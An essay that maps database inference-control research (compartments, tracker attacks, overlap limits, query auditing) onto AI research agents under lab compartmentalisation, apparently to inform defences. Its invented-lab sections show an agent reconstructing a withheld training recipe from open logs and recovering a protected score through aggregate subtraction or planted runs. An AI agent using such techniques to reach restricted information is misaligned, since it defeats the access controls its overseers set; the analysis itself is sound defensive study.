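# Inference control in multilevel secure databases as a precedent for compartmented AI agents

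## Classified databases, permitted queries and research agents

Inference control is the part of database security that deals with what people can work out from the answers a database gives them. A database can refuse every request that exceeds a user's permissions and still leave the user able to deduce a fact that the owner wanted to withhold. Researchers worked on this problem from the 1970s to the 1990s, at first for census bureaus and other holders of personal records, and later for the US military, which wanted to keep data at different levels of secrecy in one database and let people with different clearances use it.

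AI laboratories now have a version of the same problem. Some restrict their most valuable methods to the staff who need them, while a growing share of the research goes to research agents, which are AI systems that read a laboratory's files, run experiments and write code with some autonomy. An agent that may read only part of a laboratory's work may still be able to reconstruct a withheld method from what it reads. How much the older results help depends on how closely such an agent resembles the user that database researchers had in mind, who worked within a system of labels and clearances.

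### Labels, clearances and compartments

A multilevel secure (MLS) database gives each item a security label and shows users only the items at or below their clearance. In US government practice, the levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. A clearance is an authority's judgement, based on a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with material up to a given level. A label is the corresponding judgement about a piece of information. Much of the literature uses only two levels, HIGH (more protected) and LOW (less protected), because the difficulties already appear with two.

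An officer with a Secret clearance should not be able to read every Secret document in the government, and the usual remedy is need-to-know. *NCSC Technical Report* 005 (1996), the standard survey of the field by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, distinguishes an informal and a formal kind. (The NCSC was the National Computer Security Center, the US body that set criteria for secure computer products.) Under informal need-to-know, whoever holds a document decides whether a cleared colleague's job requires it. Formal need-to-know uses compartments, which are categories of information that require their own grant of access, whatever the person's general clearance. Computers enforce the informal kind through discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who may open it. They enforce the formal kind through mandatory access control, in which the system compares labels and no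 owner can waive the result.

A label is a pair (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of compartments. A user with clearance (L₁, C₁) may read an item labelled (L₂, C₂) only if L₁ is at least as high as L₂ and C₁ contains every compartment in C₂. Someone cleared for (Secret, {A}) may read items at (Confidential, no compartments) and (Secret, {A}), but not at (Secret, {B}) or (Secret, {A, B}). If two people are cleared to the same level, one for compartment A and the other for B, neither clearance ranks above the other, and neither person can read material in the other's compartment. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalized this rule in 1973, together with a companion rule against writing down, which forbids a program running at HIGH from writing into a LOW file, where it could leave secrets for LOW users to read.

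### Two readable lists and a secret pairing

The read rule's weakness is that it governs one item at a time. Sushil Jajodia of George Mason University showed this with a small personnel example in a paper printed in Burns's *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (1993), the proceedings of a 1991 workshop. In the example, an employer treats the list of employees' names and the list of salaries as unclassified, but who earns which salary is classified.

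Suppose one table lists employee numbers and names, and another lists employee numbers and salaries. A user with no clearance requests and receives the first table, then the second, and matches the numbers to link names to salaries. Thuraisingham, in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, describes this sequence as the textbook example of the inference problem. Both requests obey the read rule because both tables are at the user's level, so the user can do this without any part of the system malfunctioning.

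Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of the research institute SRI International describe a repair in the same 1991 proceedings. The designer gives each salary record a serial number and raises the classification of the table linking employee numbers to these serial numbers to SECRET. Nothing in the two readable tables then links an employee to a salary. But if both tables later gain a harmless field such as the employee's start date, a user can again match anyone who was the only person hired in a given month. The repair also doesn't stop users from drawing on outside knowledge. If they know that the director earns the most, they can tell that the largest salary on the list is the director's.

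That last step uses outside knowledge, meaning whatever the user knows that did not come from the database. Ashby and colleagues list many things a user can draw inferences from. Inside the database, these include stored values, column names, the rules that values must satisfy, the absence of a record, and the sudden disappearance of a record because somebody has raised its label. Outside it, they include specialist knowledge of the field and common sense. Many researchers exclude outside knowledge by adopting the closed-world assumption, that everything used in an inference, and everything inferred, is in the database. Jajodia acknowledged that they do this because nobody can determine precisely what a user knows, and the assumption at least makes the problem manageable.

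### Disclosure, inference, aggregation and covert channels

The word "leak" covers several different events, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

Direct disclosure happens when a LOW user receives data that carries a HIGH label. A single query that returned names beside salaries would have been a direct disclosure, because the employer had classified that pairing. The cause is a wrong label or a failed access check, and the remedy is to correct it. Inference happens when a user receives only data that is properly LOW and deduces a HIGH fact from it. Such a route from LOW to HIGH is called an inference channel. The deduction need not be certain. In Jajodia's example, a military aircraft's destination is secret but its fuel load is not. The fuel load narrows down the possible destinations, and if many of them need the same amount, the authorities may decide to accept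 the risk.

Aggregation occurs when someone judges a collection to be more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Jajodia treated the salary case separately because the sensitive information there is the exact link between a person and a figure, not the quantity of data in the two lists. Ashby and colleagues add that most aggregation rules exist to block an inference that the full collection would allow, such as the size of the agency's staff. Aggregation is therefore a decision about labels, usually based on an inference that whoever wrote the rule may never have stated.

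By Jajodia's criterion, a covert channel requires an active party at each level and an encoding scheme between them, whereas an inference requires only an active party at LOW. For example, a program at HIGH might lock a shared file for one second to signal a 1 and leave it free for one second to signal a 0, while a program at LOW keeps trying the file and records the result. Removing the HIGH program would close this channel, but it would not prevent an inference, because the data needed for an inference is already at LOW. As Ashby and colleagues point out, the inference therefore comes out the same even if the HIGH item is no longer in the database or was never in it.

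The distinction mattered to anyone buying a secure system. The US Department of Defense graded computer systems from D up to A1, and the higher grades demanded increasing assurance against covert channels. Jajodia warned that even a database at the top grade would not stop inference. Ashby and colleagues explain that the grading criteria contained no direct requirement on inference because it depends on the values in a particular database and what they mean to a particular organisation. An evaluator who examines the software product sees neither. Similarly, flawless enforcement of file permissions is worthwhile for a laboratory today, but it does not prevent inference.

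### Two strands of research

Thuraisingham traces the early work, at the start of the 1970s, to statistical databases and to organisations such as the census bureau. A statistical database answers queries with counts, sums and averages and is meant to hide individual records. A bureau may want to publish the average income of a district without revealing the income of its only doctor, and a hospital may want to release disease counts without identifying a patient. The concern was privacy, and clearances played no part because any member of the public could be a user and no user was allowed to see the protected records.

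The second strand grew out of US defence research, which began in the mid-1970s and accelerated in the 1980s. A 1982 summer study for the US Air Force set much of its agenda, and from 1988 an Air Force laboratory paid for a series of small workshops. Twenty researchers attended the fourth, in Rhode Island in April 1991. The sponsor's representative announced there that delivery of SeaView, a prototype MLS database, would complete the 1982 programme. But Jajodia told the meeting that a complete and applicable solution to the inference problem remained out of reach and that people should regard it as open.

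The NCSC left inference out of its 1991 interpretation of the security criteria for databases because no technique had yet gained broad acceptance. Five years later, a report by Ashby and colleagues addressed the omission with a survey. By then, a quarter of a century of work had produced many partial methods but no standard, and the report's introduction warns that nothing in it should count as criteria.

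Users of a statistical database receive numbers computed from protected records, while users of an MLS database receive unprotected records and infer more highly classified information from them. A research agent is likely to encounter both within a few hours, as it reads open logs and average scores that include those of restricted models.

### What laboratories restrict, and what their agents do

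Little has been published about compartments inside AI laboratories. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened access to its research. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a practice called information tenting, in which employees may enter only projects for which they hold specific clearance. People developing the o1 model, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who had also received access. This is close to a formal compartment, and it covers conversation as well as files. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the account to unnamed people close to the company and links the acceleration of these measures to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a rival model that January.

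Anthropic has published more about its security, though with a different emphasis. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) last revised on 19 October, centre on hardening systems and monitoring activity inside them. The company wants comprehensive records of its AI development, and wants AI to search them for worrying conduct by insiders, "both human and AI". The public version of the roadmap is redacted to protect intellectual property, while the full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic therefore withholds parts of this document from the public but not from its full-time staff, though one document proves little about how it handles its training methods. Anthropic has also explored physical separation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October,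 according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its trained models into isolated environments soon.

The most detailed scheme is in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. It makes compartments the central principle for protecting the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and describes five levels of protection. At level two, a laboratory relies on managers and habit to uphold informal need-to-know. At level three, it sets up formal compartments with codewords, lists of authorised people, a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment, and software that enforces and logs the boundaries. Levels four and five add separate encryption keys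 and finally separate buildings and staff. According to the study, most leading developers might already meet much of what the lowest levels require.

The study acknowledges that a method is harder to confine than a file. Some methods can be described in a few sentences, and a competitor might partly infer a new model's design from published benchmark results, or from the model's outputs and speed. The study also names internal AI tools as a hazard. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may complete a programmer's line with code from a repository that the programmer cannot open. In database terms, this is direct disclosure through an intermediary with broader permissions than the person it serves. A laboratory can fix this by giving the assistant only the programmer's own permissions, but inference would still be a problem.

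One of the study's fictional scenarios closely resembles the inference problem in databases. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on that data. At level three, a colleague with access to the recipe writes a sanitised summary, which reaches her compartment through a logged channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this as a success because an intruder in her compartment would find the summary but not the recipe. A database researcher would also ask what a reader who knows the field could infer from the summary, or from five such summaries together. The scenario's monitoring reacts to unusual patterns of requests between compartments but does not calculate what the released summaries reveal together.

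The share of work done by agents is easier to establish, at least for Anthropic. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described heavy internal use of the model for coding, data generation and other agentic tasks. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August 2026 report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production codebases, and that research had become significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the October roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI.

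An agent with duties on that scale has to read a great deal. A Fortune (2026) article on AI helpers for the military and the intelligence agencies quotes an interviewee who calls this a Catch-22, because a system with enough information to do its job has too much. The operational requirements in the NCSC survey conflict in the same way, since they call for protecting information from inference and for giving employees whatever information their jobs require.

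Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that classical access-control models, including Bell and LaPadula's, assumed human users, static resources and well-defined trust boundaries, while agents retrieve, delegate and combine in long chains. Tallam asks whether a result that an agent has assembled from individually authorised sources is itself authorised, and calls this question "aggregation inference", though most of what the term covers was simply called inference in the older vocabulary. Tallam also observes that such failures need no attacker. This seems right, because an agent trying to explain an odd result may deduce a restricted method while doing its job well. In the defence setting, by contrast, the survey by Ashby and colleagues identifies the insider as the main threat.

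Ashby and colleagues state that research on inference and aggregation had dealt only with people who lack the clearance for what they learn, and not with cleared colleagues who work out more than their jobs require. The organisation already trusts those colleagues to protect the information, and a breach of informal need-to-know may lead to dismissal or a lawsuit, but not to prison. A laboratory at RAND's level two would be using informal need-to-know, so this limit on the research needs attention before the database results can be applied there.

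The gap affects the defences more than the attacks. Anyone who makes the same calculation from permitted answers learns the same secret, whether or not they hold a clearance. Many of the defences, however, rely on labels, and there are none where a manager judges each request individually. It is also unclear whether an agent should count as cleared or uncleared. Laboratories test their models for dangerous tendencies, which is a sort of vetting, but an agent is not subject to the legal penalties that back a human clearance. Treating the agent as an uncleared user is the cautious choice, and the old results apply most directly in that case.

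### The example lab

The example lab is an invented laboratory that has made this choice and set up formal compartments. Its open level holds run logs, compute bookings, evaluation scores pooled over several models, and shared code. Compartment P holds a pretraining data recipe, which lists the sources of the text that a new model first learns from, their proportions, and how the text is filtered. Compartment R holds a reinforcement learning method, a way of improving a model by rewarding its better answers. Both agents may read the open level. Agent P may also read compartment P, and agent R may also read compartment R. For agent R, the recipe is therefore HIGH and everything it may read is LOW. For agent P, the reinforcement learning method is HIGH.

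Suppose agent R has to explain why its method has suddenly begun to work better on mathematics. The run logs show that the newest base model was trained on the same amount of text as its predecessor. The compute bookings include a two-week job on ordinary processors shortly before training, the sort of job needed to filter text. The pooled scores have risen by nine points in mathematics and fallen by two in general knowledge. The shared code has a new function that strips page layout out of scientific papers. Without opening any file in compartment P, agent R concludes that the people there have replaced some of their general web text with heavily filtered mathematical papers. The conclusion may be wrong in detail, but it contains a good part of the recipe.

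Related failures would look different in the same laboratory. If an employee had saved the recipe in the shared code by mistake and agent R had read it, that would have been direct disclosure. If the laboratory had ruled that a single run log is open but a full year of logs belongs in P, that would have been an aggregation rule. If agent P had booked jobs whose lengths in minutes encoded the proportions of the recipe, for agent R to read from the booking sheet, the two would have operated a covert channel, which is the only one of these cases that needs agent P's help.

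| Database term | In an MLS database | In the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person with a clearance, or a program acting for that person | Agent P or agent R, perhaps in many copies at once |
| Query | A statement in a query language | Opening a file, searching the code, running an experiment |
| Answer | Rows of a table, or a count, sum or average | File contents, log lines, pooled scores, the result of an experiment |
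| Label | A level and compartments attached to a table, row or single value | "Open", "P" or "R" attached to a repository, a log store or a score sheet |
| History | The user's past queries and the answers to them | The agent's transcripts and saved notes, and whatever other copies pass on to it |

The match is good for labels and tolerable for users, though clearance officers never had to consider a user who could run as fifty copies and combine their findings. It is loosest for queries, because a database user can ask only about what others have stored, while agent R can produce new data. It can train a small model on a mixture it chooses, compare the result with the pooled scores, adjust the mixture and try again. Each trial produces new evidence about the recipe, and that evidence gets whatever label the laboratory gives to agent R's own work. The agent also starts with more outside knowledge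 than the clerk in the salary case, since its language model has learned from a large body of published research, including some on which data mixtures improve performance in mathematics.

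## Tracker attacks: calculating a forbidden answer from permitted ones

In the example lab, the pooled evaluation scores form a small statistical database. Each training run is a record, the run's score is the protected value, and agent R sees only figures that combine several runs. In the 1970s, several groups of researchers studied how well this kind of pooling protects a single record. They found that users who may choose which records go into each total can nearly always recover a single value by adding and subtracting a few permitted answers.

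### Why very large groups are as risky as very small ones

The query set of a statistical query is the group of records that the system counts or adds up to answer it. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, illustrated the danger with twelve employees of an invented university. Users cannot ask about anyone by name, but they can ask for counts and totals over any group they can describe by sex, department, position or salary, combining these descriptions with AND, OR and NOT.

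| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
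| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science. A count query for that description returns 1, so the total salary for the same description must be Dodd's salary. The user has learned a protected value from permitted answers, which is called a compromise. The natural defence is to set a minimum size k and refuse any query that matches fewer than k records.

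A minimum query set size isn't enough, because a user can ask about everyone except one person and subtract the answer from the total. The salaries of all twelve employees add up to 194, and those of everyone except female professors of computer science add up to 179. The difference, 15, is Dodd's salary. The system therefore also has to refuse query sets with more than n − k records, where n is the number of records in the database. With n = 12 and k = 2, it answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people.

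Denning and Schlörer (1983) point out in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that the total for a large group is harmless in itself. The system refuses it because of the few records the group leaves out. According to Denning's textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982), refusing the grand total achieves nothing, since a user can calculate it by adding the answer for any permitted group to the answer for everyone outside that group.

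### Padding the group, then subtracting the padding

Jan Schlörer of the University of Ulm had shown in 1975 how to get around both limits with a tracker, a permitted query condition that lets a user calculate the answer to a forbidden query. The user adds other records to the forbidden group until it is large enough, then subtracts their contribution from the result.

The target is again Dodd's salary, now with k = 2. The user asks for the total salary of all women, which is 90 for five people. The user then asks for the total salary of all women who are not professors of computer science, which is 75 for four people. The difference, 15, is the total salary of the women who are professors of computer science. The counts, 5 and 4, confirm that Dodd is the only one, so her salary is 15. The condition "female and not a professor of computer science" is called an individual tracker because it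 is used to track down one person.

Schlörer's original version used only counts, so the user had to guess the value. The subtraction gives 0 for a guess of 25 and 1 for a guess of 15. Palme extended the method to totals, so the user no longer had to guess.

An individual tracker works only if the user knows enough about the target to single them out. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science can't tell her from Irons, and learns just that one of the two earns 15. The user also needs a new tracker for every target.

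Denning and her co-authors removed the second weakness with the general tracker, a single condition that works for the whole database. A general tracker T is any condition whose query set has at least 2k and at most n − 2k records, which here means 4 to 8. "Male" qualifies, with seven. Let q(C) stand for the count or total over the records that satisfy a condition C. The user first finds the figure for the whole database, Q = q(T) + q(not T), which is 104 + 90 = 194 for salaries. For any C with too few records, the forbidden answer is then

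q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q.

If C is "female professor of computer science", then "C or male" covers the seven men and Dodd, who together earn 119. "C or not male" covers the five women, who earn 90. Adding these sums and subtracting the 194 that all twelve people earn gives Dodd's salary, 119 + 90 − 194 = 15.

The formula works because each record outside C belongs to exactly one of the two groups, depending on whether it is in T, and so contributes once to the sum of the two answers. Each record inside C belongs to both groups and contributes twice. The sum therefore equals Q, the total for the whole database, plus the total for C, and subtracting Q leaves the total for C.

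The system will also answer every query involved. T has between 2k and n − 2k records, and C adds fewer than k, so "C or T" has at least 2k records and fewer than n − k. "Not T" also has between 2k and n − 2k records, so the same bounds hold for "C or not T". If C is forbidden because it has too many records, the user applies the formula to "not C" and subtracts the result from Q.

### Trackers are common and easy to find

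Denning and colleagues proved that a database must contain a general tracker whenever n is at least 4k and users can distinguish at least 2k + 1 kinds of record. With k = 2, five kinds are enough. With that many separate kinds, some combination of them always has a size in the middle range. Real databases easily meet the condition. In a sample of 100 records from a medical database, Schlörer found that ten characteristics or fewer singled out 98 of them. An owner can't remove this variety without spoiling the database, because it also makes the data interesting to study.

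Finding a tracker takes little effort. Denning describes an algorithm she developed with Schlörer that widens one group and narrows another until the size of either falls in the right range. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable kinds of record, and in an experiment on a medical database one or two queries were often enough. Schlörer also calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are general trackers, so a user can find one by guessing.

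The remaining hope was to raise k. No general tracker can exist once k exceeds n/4, but the system then refuses about half of all possible group sizes. Denning and colleagues found pairs of conditions, called double trackers, that work for k as high as n/3. Schlörer went further with the union tracker, part of the work he set out in *Disclosure from Statistical Databases* (1980). It uses two or more conditions that match no records in common. Each must match at least k records and at most n − k − g, where g is the size of the largest group of records that users can't tell apart. To isolate a record, the user picks a condition that does not match it, adds the record to that group, and subtracts the group's original result from the new one.

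In the table of employees, g is 2 because no query can distinguish Cook from Knapp. Suppose the system sets k = 4 and so answers only for groups of four to eight. "Female" has five records and "male professor" has four, and together they form a union tracker. The male professors together earn 71, and with Dodd added the total is 86, so Dodd's salary is again 15. To isolate a man, the user pads the query with the women instead. Union trackers can work for k almost as high as n/2, above which the system would answer no queries. Denning concludes that controls based only on the size of the query set are "doomed to failure".

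Simplifying the query language doesn't help much either. Users who may join descriptions only with AND can still calculate the figures for OR and NOT by adding and subtracting the answers to simpler queries. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both keep individual records completely secret and give exact statistics for arbitrary groups. Adding noise makes the statistics inexact, while limiting overlap between groups, which other researchers were studying at the same time, restricts which groups users can choose.

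The attack also applies to databases that people query through a language model. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists subtracting one aggregate answer from another among the attacks on such interfaces. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent's individually legitimate queries may together disclose what no single query would.

### Limiting how far groups may overlap

Every tracker compares two groups that are almost the same. The women, and the women without Dodd, have four members in common. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, asked how much harder an attack becomes if the system refuses any query that shares more than r records with an earlier one. In their model, users name the records they want, and every query adds up exactly k values, so that k is now a fixed size and no longer a minimum. The user knows l of the values in advance. To discover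 one more, the user needs at least

1 + (k − (l + 1)) / r

queries. For groups of ten with an overlap of at most two, and a user who knows nothing in advance, this gives 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so at least six queries. For a user who already knows four of the values, it falls to 1 + 5/2 = 3.5, so four.

The first query includes ten values, and the user wants to isolate one of them. The user can cancel an unwanted value only if it appears in another query, and each further query can repeat at most two of the original ten. The user doesn't need to cancel values they already know.

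The bound is a minimum, and actual attacks may take longer. With groups of three and an overlap of at most one, five queries reveal the seventh value in this set:

- q₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- q₂ = x₄ + x₅ + x₆
- q₃ = x₁ + x₄ + x₇
- q₄ = x₂ + x₅ + x₇
- q₅ = x₃ + x₆ + x₇

The sum of the last three answers includes each of the first six values once and x₇ three times. Subtracting q₁ and q₂ leaves three times x₇. No two groups share more than one record, so the system has no grounds to refuse the queries.

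Dobkin and colleagues generalised this attack. If each query covers k records and any two queries share at most one, 2k − 1 queries are enough when the database has at least k² − k + 1 records. They also proved that with fewer than k(k + 1)/2 records, a user without outside knowledge can't succeed. When each query covers ten records, a database of fewer than 55 records is safe from such a user, while 19 queries are enough to compromise one with 91 or more. They found this somewhat encouraging because it showed that limiting the overlap and the number of queries could protect a database.

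Later reviewers were more critical of overlap control. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, found that for typical settings the minimum number of queries an attack requires is too small to hinder an attacker in practice. The system also has to compare each new query with all of the user's earlier ones, and it can't stop several users from combining their answers. Above all, it can no longer publish both a figure for all patients and one for the patients who received a particular treatment. Most statistical studies need that kind of comparison, and Denning and Schlörer dismissed overlap control as having no practical interest. Query auditing, which checks what a user could deduce from all past answers, is more precise than counting shared records.

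Attacks like the five-query one require an attacker to choose the members of each group exactly. Denning notes that this may be difficult for users who can only select records by description and must plan their queries by hand.

### Ten training runs

Neither of those difficulties would hinder agent R. Suppose the example lab has finished ten training runs and offers a scoring tool at the open level. The tool accepts any list of two or more run numbers and returns the total of those runs' scores on a mathematics test. Runs 1 to 9 used the ordinary data recipe and scored between 58 and 63. Run 10 used the withheld recipe from compartment P and scored 75.

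Agent R asks for the total of all ten runs, which is 618, and the total of runs 1 to 9, which is 543. The difference, 75, is the value for run 10. If the lab adds the upper limit, so that lists may have only two to eight runs, agent R asks for the total of runs 8, 9 and 10, which is 197, and subtracts the total of runs 8 and 9, which is 122, to get 75 again.

Reporting averages instead of totals would change little, because multiplying an average by the number of runs restores the total. If the averages were rounded to one decimal place, agent R would see 65.7 and 61.0 and calculate 75.1. Agent R doesn't need to know beforehand which run was special, because it can isolate all ten scores in the same way and see which one stands out.

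Overlap control could protect these runs if every total covered exactly five runs and no two totals shared more than one. The database would then be small enough to be safe, since its ten runs are fewer than 5 × 6/2 = 15. But the lab could publish only two totals, because three such groups would need at least twelve different runs. The lab would also have to treat all copies of agent R as a single user. Otherwise, one copy could ask about runs 6 to 10 and another about runs 5 to 9, and subtracting one total from the other would reveal by how much run 10 had beaten run 5.

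A stronger defense, which Denning and colleagues mention as a possibility, is to divide the records into fixed blocks that no query may split. The lab might permanently pair run 9 with run 10 and release only their total of 138. No series of queries could then separate the two scores. The protection fails if agent R knows the score of run 9, as it would if run 9 had been its own experiment.

Agent R can also get a forbidden answer by adding data of its own. In the 1970s, Lance Hoffman observed that a user who can add dummy records can pad any group to the required size. Denning thought this might not be a serious threat, because people with access only to statistics usually can't add records. But Agent R can train an eleventh run that scores 60, ask for the total of runs 10 and 11, which is 135, and subtract 60 to get run 10's score.

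*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) also used planted records, to attack the privacy protections of Clio, Anthropic's platform for summarising how people use its AI. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which includes a threat model for research data about Claude's users, treats planting as possible but far too difficult for the reward. An outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing the research question or the sampling period, and the conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling and pass a human review. Agent R would face none of these obstacles, since the lab routinely scores its runs.

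### What a subtraction can and cannot reveal

The other nine runs average about 60, so if run 10 differed from them only in its recipe, Agent R has learned that the withheld recipe adds roughly 15 points in mathematics. That helps Agent R judge whether the method is worth rediscovering. But if run 10 also used a larger model, Agent R can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from the recipe.

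A tracker recovers a number already stored in a record, and a mathematics score doesn't contain the details of the recipe, such as its rules for filtering text. Agent R could repeat the subtraction for every test the lab runs and build a profile of run 10's strengths and weaknesses, which would narrow down the plausible recipes. It could also compare the results of its own experiments with run 10's exact score. Working out the recipe from the profile or the score would take further inference from outside knowledge, a step that the theory of trackers does not cover.

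Trackers apply to any release of figures that are sums over a group's members, or from which a user can recover those sums. Average scores, success rates with known numbers of attempts, processor hours and spending all have this form. If the published categories cover everything, the user doesn't need to be able to choose groups freely. Anthropic gives an example from its own releases, which suppress figures for groups below a minimum size. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

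Medians do not add up in this way, but they offer only partial protection. Dobkin and colleagues showed that when each query returns the median of five different values, eleven queries are enough to reveal some value exactly in a database of seven or more records. Run 10, which has the highest score, would be better protected than most, because neither of the two highest scores can be the median of five. Agent R could learn that run 10 was one of the two best runs, but not which of the two was better or exactly what either had scored. The theory does not cover source code or written summaries, because nobody can subtract one document from another to obtain a third that was never released.

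The kind of data a lab adds up therefore matters as much as the number of runs it pools. Suppose the lab also had a storage dashboard that showed, for any selected group of two or more runs, the total amount of each kind of text used in training. Agent R could ask about runs 8, 9 and 10, then about runs 8 and 9, and subtract. The difference would be the amounts of web text, code and mathematical papers used in run 10, which reveal the proportions of the recipe.

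## Query auditing, and refusals that give the answer away

Query auditing works out what the answers reveal, whereas limits on size and overlap only count records. A program called an auditor keeps a history of the answers a user has received and calculates whether they jointly determine a protected value. If an answer passes the check, the user receives it unaltered. In a survey chapter of *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2008), Nabar, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Motwani explain that this appeals to statisticians because their data already contain collection errors and they would rather not add noise to figures used for important decisions.

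An offline audit checks whether queries that the database has already answered have caused a breach. An online audit checks, before each new answer, whether the database may release it. In the example lab, security staff could run an offline audit of agent R's transcripts every Friday, but an online audit would have to run each time agent R used the scoring tool. An online audit also differs from an offline audit with one extra query at the end, because an online auditor refuses some queries and the user sees the refusals. Most of the early literature treated the two kinds of audit as interchangeable.

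### Totals as rows of ones and zeros

Chin and Özsoyoğlu published Audit Expert, an auditor for queries that return totals, in 1982. As Adam and Wortmann describe it, the program turns each answered query into a row of digits, with a 1 for every record in the query set and a 0 for every other record. Adding or subtracting answers corresponds to adding or subtracting their rows. If the answered rows, each multiplied by some number, add up to a row with a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the same calculation on the answers gives that record's value. In linear algebra, the row with the single 1 is then said to lie in the span of the answered rows.

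Three of the lab's training runs are enough to show the method.

| Query | Run 8 | Run 9 | Run 10 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 8 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 122 |
| Runs 9 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 138 |
| Runs 8 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 134 |

Agent R asks for the first two totals. Adding a times the first row to b times the second gives (a, a + b, b). If any two of these entries are zero, the third must be too, so no combination isolates a run and the auditor releases both totals. Agent R then asks for the total of runs 8 and 10. The auditor refuses because the second row plus the third, minus the first, is (0, 0, 2), which isolates run 10. The same sum on the totals would give 138 + 134 − 122 = 150, twice run 10's score of 75.

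It would also have refused the total for all three runs, since subtracting the first row leaves run 10 alone. It can never release another new total for these runs, because three independent rows would let users solve for all three scores. For the same reason, an auditor of any database can release at most n − 1 independent totals about its n records. After that, users can get only figures they could already have calculated. For the lab's ten runs, the lifetime limit is nine.

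Audit Expert takes at most on the order of n² steps to process a new query on a database of n records, and Adam and Wortmann considered it suitable only for small databases. For a lab with ten thousand runs, however, that is about a hundred million simple steps per query, which is little for a modern processor. If every query must cover a continuous range, such as all runs launched between two dates, the work grows only in proportion to n, as long as there have been fewer than n queries. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* adds that Audit Expert needs much less time and storage in a static mode than in a dynamic one, and so can handle large databases too. Deciding which queries to answer is harder, and Chin and Özsoyoğlu showed that giving users as much harmless information as possible is an NP-complete problem. An auditor that answers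 queries in the order they arrive may use up its limited supply of totals on less useful ones.

The lab can allow for some outside knowledge by adding rows. If run 9 was agent R's own experiment, the auditor enters (0, 1, 0) as though it had already answered a query for that run, and then refuses the total of runs 9 and 10. This also stops agent R from training a dummy run to pad a group, provided the lab records which runs agent R launched.

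The audit protects only exact values. From the two totals it released, agent R can calculate that run 10 scored 138 − 122 = 16 points more than run 8. If agent R knows that ordinary runs score about 60, it can estimate run 10's score at about 76, one point above its actual score.

### Largest values, mixtures and yes/no facts

In his lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov presents a different test for maximum queries, which he credits to Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan. Each answer sets an upper limit on every record in its query set, and the auditor notes the lowest such limit for each record. If only one record in a query set has a limit as high as that query's answer, that record's value must equal the answer. For example, if the larger of x₁ and x₂ is 9 and the larger of x₁ and x₃ is 4, then x₁ is at most 4, so x₂ must be 9. Either x₁ or x₃ could be the 4, so neither is exposed.

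Auditing gets much harder when users may mix totals and maxima. Researchers have found polynomial-time auditors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, for totals alone and for maxima and minima together. But according to the survey in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect every exact disclosure from arbitrary sets of queries for totals and maxima unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Chin's 1986 work is the standard reference on these mixed queries. A dashboard that showed the average and the best score for any chosen group of runs would let users combine queries in this way.

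Yes/no attributes are difficult even when users can ask only for counts. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, studied this case, in which every value is 0 or 1. Deciding whether a set of counts over arbitrary groups exposes a value is coNP-hard, so again a polynomial-time auditor would require P = NP. Shmatikov gives an example with four values:

- x + y + w = 1
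- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the values could be any real numbers, there would be infinitely many solutions and the linear-algebra audit would find nothing wrong, but if they can only be 0 or 1, there is a single solution. The last two equations make x equal to y, so the first becomes 2x + w = 1. That forces x and y to be 0 and w and z to be 1, so the user has learned all four values.

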